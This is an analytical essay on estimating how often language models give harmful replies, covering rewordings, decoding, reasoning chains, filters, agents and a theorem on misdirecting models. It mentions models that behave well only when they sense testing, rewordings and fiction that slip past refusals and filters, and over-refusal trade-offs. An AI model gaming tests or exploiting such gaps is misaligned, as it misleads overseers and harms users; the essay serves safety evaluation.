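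The last column shows the worst of 25 wordings, so it exaggerates what a typical user would see. But a few bad wordings can account for most of the average. For Phi-4 and the xenophobia request, even if the other 24 rewordings never produced a harmful reply, the average p over all 25 would be 0.76%, about 8,000 times the p for the original wording.

The highest of 25 noisy estimates also tends to be too high, so Angell and colleagues drew 100 plain samples for each of 100 requests. With the original wording, 11% of the requests produced a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B, 5% from Phi-4 and 17% from Qwen2.5-7B. With the wording that had the highest estimate, the shares were 61%, 31% and 64%, so most of the effect of changing the wording is evidently real.

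Some rewordings may have made the request milder. In the examples Angell and colleagues print, "spy on people" becomes "monitor individuals", and a user who wants to dispute a credit card charge no longer admits to trying to trick the shop. A model might reasonably treat these versions less strictly. But real users also leave out such admissions, so an operator has to expect the milder wordings too.

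The table is more reassuring for greedy deployment than it looks. Even the worst rewordings have p below one half, so safe replies were still more likely than harmful ones, and greedy decoding may well have produced a safe one. To know how often a greedy service fails, a tester has to find the share of wordings whose greedy reply is harmful.

Suppose users ask for something in 1,000 equally common wordings, and the model's first token determines whether it refuses or complies. At temperature 1, the probability of a harmful reply is 0.1% for 990 of the wordings, 20% for nine and 70% for one. A service that samples at this temperature gives harmful replies 0.35% of the time. A service that uses greedy decoding always picks the most likely first token, so it complies only with the last wording, or 0.1% of the time. Greedy decoding therefore cuts the rate of harmful replies by about 70%, but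 a greedy test of one wording chosen at random would find no harmful reply 99.9% of the time.

A user who repeats a request that the greedy service refused will get the same refusal, but the user can also reword the request. If each new wording is an independent draw from the 1,000, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The same formula applies to repeated sampling, where the tokens are random instead of the wording.

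### Probability over requests

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study this case directly. Their model is deterministic, and only the request is random. If D(x) is the probability that a user sends request x and g(x) is the greedy reply, the quantity to estimate is

q = the sum of D(x) × h(g(x)) over every possible request x

For a service that samples, p(x) replaces h(g(x)) in the sum, which gives the more general version. A greedy service can meet the modal standard on every tested request and still have a q that is too high, because the test covers only a few of the requests in the sum.

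Wu and Hilton give several reasons to care about requests so rare that they never came up in training. A model may receive far more requests in use than in training, and the mix of requests may change, sometimes because someone is looking for failures. They also consider a model that behaves well only when it detects signs that it is being tested. To catch it, a tester would need a distribution of requests broad enough to give at least some probability to anything users might send.

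Their experiments used three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. An output counted as "bad" if the model's most likely next token was one particular token. The inputs were strings of random tokens, such as capital letters or English words. They ran each model on about four billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, then picked tokens that came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

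One group of methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the token more likely. The other group had two methods, neither of which searched for such inputs. The better one recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different inputs. The 65,536 records gave about four billion combinations, and the method estimated the token's probability as the share of combinations that would have produced it. Both groups beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

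Importance sampling over inputs works only if the search can find bad inputs. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but its probability is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. If a chatbot's failures were this well hidden, searches would miss them and the chatbot would appear safe.

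Chatbot use differs greatly from these experiments. Users' requests are not strings of independent random tokens, and harm is rarely a single token, which an operator could block. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work on trained language models, using a method that samples rare events in the model's internal activity. It also distinguishes finding one failure from estimating how probable failures are. A greedy test on a list of requests can find failures, but it can estimate their probability only if the list is a fair sample of what users send.

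### Models that reason before they answer

With a reasoning model, users usually judge only the final reply, but its probability depends on the chain of reasoning before it. If r is a chain of reasoning, then

p(x) = the sum of P(r | x) × P(harmful reply | x, r) over every possible chain r

The probability of a harmful reply, p, is an average over the model's chains of thought. Suppose 95% of the chains end with a decision to refuse, and 0.1% of these are followed by a harmful reply. The other 5% end with a judgment that the request is legitimate, and 90% of these are followed by a harmful reply. Then p is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 90%, or about 4.6%.

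The greedy chain probably ends in refusal. A tester who kept that chain and sampled thousands of final replies after it would estimate p at 0.1%, which is 46 times too low. Spreading 1,000 replies over ten chains is not much better, because there is a 60% chance that all ten chains end in refusal. With one reply from each of 1,000 chains, the tester would find about 46 harmful replies.

Decoding only the final reply greedily doesn't help either. If an operator still sampled the chain, the model in this example would comply after the bad 5% of chains, so p would be 5%.

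Decoding the whole output greedily would produce one chain of thought per request, but the longer the chain, the more chances rounding differences have to change a token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found this problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a small difference in the early tokens can lead to a different chain of thought.

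Outside testers can only sample complete outputs from some commercial models. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users can't turn the reasoning off, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* adds that Fable 5 never returns the raw chain. Testers therefore can't hold a chain fixed. However, each request draws a new chain and reply together, which gives the right average without extra work. Users can still set the effort level, which controls how much the model reasons. The default is medium for Opus 5.5 and high for Fable 5.2. Longer reasoning might make harmful replies more or less common, so test results at one effort level may not apply to another.

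A very small p is harder to estimate for reasoning models. Angell and colleagues show how to extend importance sampling to these models, using weights based on the joint probability of the chain of thought and the reply, but they leave the experiment to future work. The weights would become more uneven as the chain gets longer, since a 1% difference in probability per token compounds to a weight of more than 400 million over 2,000 tokens.

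### Filters

Many services also run a classifier that can block a harmful reply after the model has written it. As before, if it misses a share s of the harmful replies, the probability that a user receives one is

p × s

With p = 0.1% and s = 1%, that is one in 100,000. Here s has to be the miss rate on this model's own harmful replies, but developers usually measure it on harmful text from elsewhere.

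A filter can miss a much larger share of the model's harmful replies than of the harmful texts in the developer's test set. Suppose it misses 0.5% of plainly harmful text and 50% of harmful text presented as fiction. If 1% of the harmful texts in the test set are fiction, the filter misses about 1% of the set. But safety training has removed most of the plainly harmful replies, so fiction makes up 40% of the harmful replies the model still produces, and the filter misses about 20% of them overall. If the model produces a harmful reply to 0.1% of requests (p = 0.1%), users receive one about once in 5,000 requests, 20 times as often as the developer calculated. The model and the filter fail on the same kind of text, perhaps because their developers trained both on similar examples.

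A second filter helps less if it misses many of the same replies as the first. Two filters that each miss 1% of harmful replies would together miss one in 10,000 if their errors were independent. If the second misses half of what gets past the first, they miss one in 200. Shared errors can also distort the test. If the judge that measures harm overlooks the same replies as the filter, the tester will find almost no harm in what gets through.

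Filters that check requests behave differently from filters that check replies when users try again. Suppose that, without a filter, every request in a group has a 1% chance of getting a harmful reply. One filter blocks replies and independently misses 1% of the harmful ones. Another blocks requests and always lets through the same 1% of them. Either way, an average of one attempt in 10,000 gives a harmful reply. But after 1,000 attempts at one randomly chosen request, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 9.5% with the reply filter and only 1% with the request filter, because repeating a blocked request never gets it through, though rewording it might.

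Anthropic runs Claude Opus 5.5 with two classifiers that filter requests, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. When either declines a request, the developer's software receives the label "refusal", even if the model itself didn't refuse. Tests through this service therefore measure the model and its classifiers together. This is the right way to measure the risk to users, but it doesn't show what p would be if a classifier failed. Anthropic's page on the model doesn't give the classifiers' miss rates, so readers can't use it to calculate that p from the test results.

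Developers can also have declined requests retried automatically on a different model. For Claude Fable 5.2, the permitted substitutes are two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Suppose classifiers decline 95% of a certain kind of harmful request, the main model gives harmful replies to 0.1% of the rest, and the substitute gives harmful replies to 1% of the declined requests, after any filters of its own. Users would then receive harmful replies to 0.96% of all these requests, almost entirely from the substitute. Those replies may be less dangerous if the older model knows less, but a test of the main model would miss nearly all of them.

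## Whether a rare harmful reply should count as a safety failure

Suppose a tester has correctly measured p for the wording, settings and filters that users get, and found one harmful reply in 10,000. People can agree on that number and still disagree about whether the model is safe. Angell and colleagues open their paper with the usual argument that it is unsafe, which is that people query language models billions of times a day, so even rare harmful behavior will occur. This argument from scale has four premises.

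1. The service samples its replies, so improbable ones sometimes come up.
2. People send the relevant requests very many times.
3. One harmful reply does harm that the refusals don't undo.
4. Nothing stops the reply after the model has written it.

If all four hold, p must be tiny. The earlier limit, p ≤ k/(n × s), expresses the same argument, because premise 2 makes n large, premise 3 keeps k small, and premise 4 puts s close to 1. Premise 1 fails for a service that decodes greedily. Premise 4 is only partly true of services with filters, but filters do fail. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that some content got past company filters that should have blocked it, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity. Most of the disagreement is about premises 2 and 3.

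### How often people send risky requests

For premise 2, n should again count only the risky requests, not total traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the service handled 2 billion messages a day, a million would contain such signs. With p = 10⁻⁶ on those messages, the model would give one harmful reply a day on average. Applying the same p to total traffic would overestimate this as 2,000 a day.

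For this kind of harm, however, premise 2 still holds after the correction. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, and 0.15% of 900 million is 1.35 million people a week. If each of them gets one reply that matters and p is 0.1%, then 1,350 people a week get a harmful reply. If p is one in a million, about 70 people a year still do.

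The calculation needs a value of p that describes ordinary risky conversations. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's desired behavior 91% of the time. It would be wrong to apply the other 9% to 1.35 million people and conclude that there are more than 120,000 failures a week. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. A reply can also fall short of the desired behavior without being harmful.

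The number of risky messages is uncertain too. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 0.05% of messages are risky, about 96% of the flagged ones are false alarms, and a company that used the number of flagged messages as n would overestimate n 21-fold.

One persistent user is a different case from many ordinary users, even when the probability of a harmful reply is the same. If a request has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful reply, the expected number of harmful replies is one whether 1,000 people send it once each or one person sends it 1,000 times, and the chance of at least one is 63%. But an ordinary user who receives the harmful reply may not have wanted it, and nothing in their behavior distinguishes them from the other 999. The persistent user was looking for it, and the operator can see the repeated attempts.

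A Chinese national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), requires providers to announce rules, such as suspending the service, for users who repeatedly enter illegal or harmful content. A limit of 20 attempts would cut the persistent user's chance of getting a harmful reply from 63% to 2%, as long as the user can't open new accounts. It would not help the 1,000 separate people, because only a lower p or a better filter can protect them.

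### Harm that one reply completes

Whether premise 3 holds depends on what still has to happen before the reply causes harm. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of people who use language models regularly, distinguishes failed outputs, which make extra work for the user, from harmful ones, whose consequences another prompt can't undo. One participant asked about sterilizing lab specimens and got a reply that recommended treating live frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. That harm required someone to follow the advice, and the participant could see that it was wrong.

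A person in crisis may be unable to judge a reply, and one that is cruel or encourages harm can do damage as soon as they read it, even if 999 other people received good replies. The risk also grows over a conversation. If each of 50 replies has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 5%. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) adds that a message can look harmless alone but mean something else after earlier signs of distress, sometimes from a separate conversation. This harm is therefore better measured per conversation, and a test that sends each request on its own may measure the wrong probability.

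A single reply can also do the full harm of leaking a secret, but only if the recipient can tell that the secret is real. Anyone can check a password by trying it, but a private medical detail is much harder to check. A model that produces many false details along with the true one has therefore disclosed less than the at-least-one rate suggests. For example, the control model guessed the right bus number within 64 attempts but had disclosed nothing.

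The harm from a technical procedure depends even more on the reader. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request three times in 1,000, and one in three of those replies is correct. A user who can recognize the correct procedure has a 63% chance of getting it within 1,000 samples and is almost certain to get it within 10,000. A user who can't has to pick one of the compliant replies, and has a one in three chance of picking a correct one, however many samples they draw. (Comparing the replies would help if the correct ones agreed with each other more often than the wrong ones, as in majority voting.) So for this harm, p overstates the danger from users without expertise and is a poor measure of the danger from users with it, unless the judge also checks accuracy.

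### Agents that take hundreds of steps

An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or sending emails. A task may take hundreds of steps, any of which could go wrong. Suppose a task has 400 steps and each has a 0.2% chance of a harmful action, independently of the others. The most likely action is safe at every step, so every step passes the modal standard. But 55% of runs contain at least one harmful action, so a run is more likely to be harmful than safe.

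Keeping the risk to one task in a million would require a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per step. That is probably far too small to measure by sampling, but the requirement is also pessimistic. If the agent's failures mostly come from misunderstanding the task at the start, many harmful steps will fall in the same few runs, and fewer runs will go wrong than the formula predicts. Many actions are also reversible, such as overwriting a file that has a backup, though some are not, such as emailing a customer's records.

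If only five of the 400 steps allow an irreversible action, the limit for each of those five rises to 2 × 10⁻⁷. An operator can also require a person to approve those actions, which weakens premise 4. If that person catches 99% of the harmful actions, the limit rises to 2 × 10⁻⁵. For agents, it may be easier to change what happens after the model's decision than to reduce p by another factor of 100.

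### Whether the behavior is gone or only suppressed

A second argument for taking small probabilities seriously applies regardless of traffic. If a model still occasionally gives harmful replies, safety training has suppressed the behavior without removing it, and a change of context could make it common again. Hajra and colleagues argue that safety training typically does this, and Nguyen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from harmful replies that appear only after repeated sampling.

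The probability of a harmful reply has to be large enough to show that the model can still write harmful instructions, because the softmax gives every string a positive probability. A model that picked tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular 200-token reply with probability 10⁻⁹⁴⁰, and the total would be negligible even if a great many wordings counted as the same reply. A model that writes coherent, harmful instructions once in 1,000 samples must have kept most of what it needs to write them. Hajra and colleagues plotted 1,024 replies from Llama-2-13B-Chat to each of three harmful requests, arranged by similarity of meaning. The unsafe replies mostly formed compact clusters apart from the refusals, with some overlap, so they look more like a second way of responding than like refusals that went slightly wrong.

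The rewordings described earlier give good support to the other half of the argument, that context can bring the behavior back. But they also weaken the case for measuring p very precisely on one wording. For Phi-4 and the gender request, an ordinary rewording raised the estimate by a factor of more than 100 million. A tiny p on one request is therefore weak evidence that the behavior is gone, though a large p is still a warning sign.

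### A theorem about what context can do

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the suppression argument a mathematical form. They assume that every sentence has a score between −1 (very bad behavior) and +1 (very good), and that the distribution of the model's text, before any prompt, is a mixture of two components:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

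P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component. (Here α and β have different meanings from those in earlier sections.) The theorem has three conditions:

- α is greater than zero.
- After every possible prompt, the average score of P₋ is at most γ, a negative number.
- The two components stay distinguishable. However much text P₋ has already produced, the KL divergence between the two components' distributions for the next sentence averages more than β.

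Then, for any ε above zero, there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. The prompt needs at most

(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences. The proof works like Bayesian updating. After some text, the odds that the model continues as P₋ are

[α/(1 − α)] × [P₋(text)/P₊(text)]

so text that is much more probable under P₋ raises those odds. Because the components stay distinguishable, there is always more text that raises them further.

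With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 3.5 sentences for α = 10⁻⁶ and 6.3 for α = 10⁻¹², so making the bad component a million times less likely adds fewer than three sentences. The theorem therefore gives little support to the distributional standard, although people may read it as supporting it. Under its assumptions, a model with a tiny α is almost as easy to misdirect as one with a moderate α, and only α = 0 removes the guarantee. The theorem supports removing the behavior or putting safeguards outside the model, but it only weakly supports reducing p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹².

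The theorem depends mainly on its mixture assumption. Any distribution can be written as a mixture of two others, but the theorem requires one of them to behave badly after every prompt. For example, a model might ignore its prompt and make each sentence harmful with probability 1%, independently of the rest. Its p is positive, but no prompt can raise it. If this model contained a component with weight α that always wrote harmful sentences, it would produce n harmful sentences in a row with probability at least α. The actual probability is 0.01ⁿ, which falls below any positive α as n grows, so α must be zero. A positive p therefore doesn't imply a positive α, and the theorem doesn't apply to this model.

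The counterexample is extreme, since real models do respond to their prompts. A more realistic difficulty is that a model may recover, so that text that starts badly turns into a refusal a few sentences later. In that case P₋ doesn't behave badly after every prompt, and the second condition fails. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their division into components is one way to model the idea, and that real behavior is harder to score than their sentence-by-sentence scale assumes.

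"Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" also reports experiments on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract P₋, the model's badly behaved component, so the experiments used a version fine-tuned to behave badly in its place. The model's behavior changed after roughly three sentences, about as many as the fitted theory predicted. This is reasonable evidence that the theory's account of updating fits that model. But the behaviors tested were disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, so the experiments don't show that the same holds for dangerous instructions, or for current models with filters around them.

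A low p may not mean that a model is hard to misdirect. In these experiments, β was about five times as large for the safety-tuned model as for the base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training lowers α but makes the bad component easier to distinguish. Suppose training reduced α from 1% to 10⁻⁸ and raised β from 4 to 20. The main term of the bound, log(1/α)/β, would fall from 1.15 sentences to 0.92, so the model would be no harder to misdirect even though it behaved far better on ordinary requests.

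### The case that the standard is too strict

Some critics object that no technology has zero failures. This is a good answer to anyone who demands p = 0, but the distributional standard requires only a negligible p, and the aviation limit mentioned earlier isn't zero either. The objection is more useful as a reason to compare a model with its alternatives, since a model that gives bad medical advice once in 10,000 replies may be safer than whatever its users would otherwise consult.

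Critics have a stronger case when they object to counting failures without weighing their severity. Yuan and colleagues had a reasoning model grade the harm in each unsafe reply from several models as negligible, low, moderate or high. The models trained for safe completions had fewer unsafe replies graded moderate or high than those trained to comply or refuse. Two models with the same p can therefore differ in how much harm they do, and a model with three times the p could be safer if its unsafe replies are vague enough. The grades are a model's estimates of likely harm, though, and don't measure actual harm.

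How much risk a reply adds also depends on what the user could easily find without it, so a reply that repeats the first page of a web search adds little. Refusals can do harm too. Someone in crisis who gets a curt refusal may be worse off than someone who gets a sympathetic reply and a helpline number, but a judge that checks only for harmful content would give both replies the same label.

Refusing more harmful requests can also mean refusing more legitimate ones. Suppose a model gives each request a noisy danger score and refuses every request above a cut-off. The scores for each kind of request follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the curve for legitimate requests is centered on 0. The table shows the share of legitimate requests the model must refuse to miss only a given share of harmful ones, depending on the distance between the centers of the two curves.

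| Harmful requests answered | Legitimate requests refused, harmful ones centered on 4 | Legitimate requests refused, harmful ones centered on 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.7% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 39% | 1.1% |
| 0.0001% | 77% | 11% |

Suppose one request in 1,000 on some topic is harmful. In the middle column, lowering the harmful reply rate from 1% to 0.1% causes about 15,000 additional refusals of legitimate requests for each harmful reply it prevents. That might be justified to prevent help with a weapon, but not to prevent a rude joke. In the last column, the figure is about 190 refusals. A stricter cut-off requires more refusals for each harmful reply prevented, while a model that is better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones can reduce both harmful replies and mistaken refusals.

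OpenAI reported a result of this second sort in May 2026. It gave ChatGPT short notes about safety-relevant matters from a user's earlier conversations. In difficult multi-conversation tests, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes, which is encouraging because it suggests the added caution did not noticeably worsen ordinary use. But a preference test doesn't count wrongly refused requests, and everyday chats probably contain few of the borderline requests that a more cautious model might wrongly refuse. The result shows that the trade-off can be avoided in some cases, but not how steep it is at the values of p that the argument from scale requires.

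### Rates that someone has called acceptable

Regulators seldom set a numerical limit on how often a model may give a harmful reply, but China's have. The standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, in force since November 2025, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks, and its reference test uses at least 1,000 questions. The test also expects a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, with at least 300 questions of each kind. Setting both limits is sensible because a model then can't pass by refusing everything.

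However, 90% is a very lenient limit on rare harm. The standard gives the same weight to every risk, from inciting subversion of the state to unfair competition. If 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 covered one risk, a model that failed all 50 and nothing else would score 97.5% and pass. The refusal limit has a similar weakness. A model that answered each forbidden question 4% of the time would meet it on average, but a user who asked one 17 times would have an even chance of getting an answer. These rates can identify a badly trained model, but meeting them doesn't settle the argument from scale.

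Measured failure rates for current models are often too high for this dispute to arise. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found average failure rates across three runs ranging from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4. On three prompts, all seven models failed, meaning that at least two of each model's three replies were unacceptable. This two-of-three rule is close to judging a model by its most likely reply, because a model that gave a child an unacceptable reply one time in ten would fail under it less than 3% of the time.

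### Which standard fits which harm

Under the cost rule given earlier, judging a model by its most likely kind of reply suits only borderline requests, such as a request for a joke that some people would find tasteless. An operator who considers a rude reply ten times as bad as a needless refusal should already want p below about 9%. Around 33 harmless samples in a row can establish that.

For the more serious harms, the distributional standard fits better, but what it should limit depends on how the harm comes about.

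| Kind of harm | What to limit |
|---|---|
| Message to a person in crisis | Expected number of harmful conversations, alongside the number of unhelpful refusals |
| Leaked secret | Chance that anyone obtains it and can confirm it, including by repeated attempts |
| Irreversible agent action | Probability per task, after any human approval |
| Dangerous technical procedure | Chance that someone obtains a correct version and can recognize it |

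The last row leaves the most room for disagreement. A p of one in 10,000 may be tolerable if few people ask for the procedure, most of them can't tell a correct version from a wrong one, and the correct version is easy to find elsewhere. The same p is far too high if the procedure could kill thousands of people and a single expert would recognize the correct version, because the operator has to assume that this expert will keep asking.
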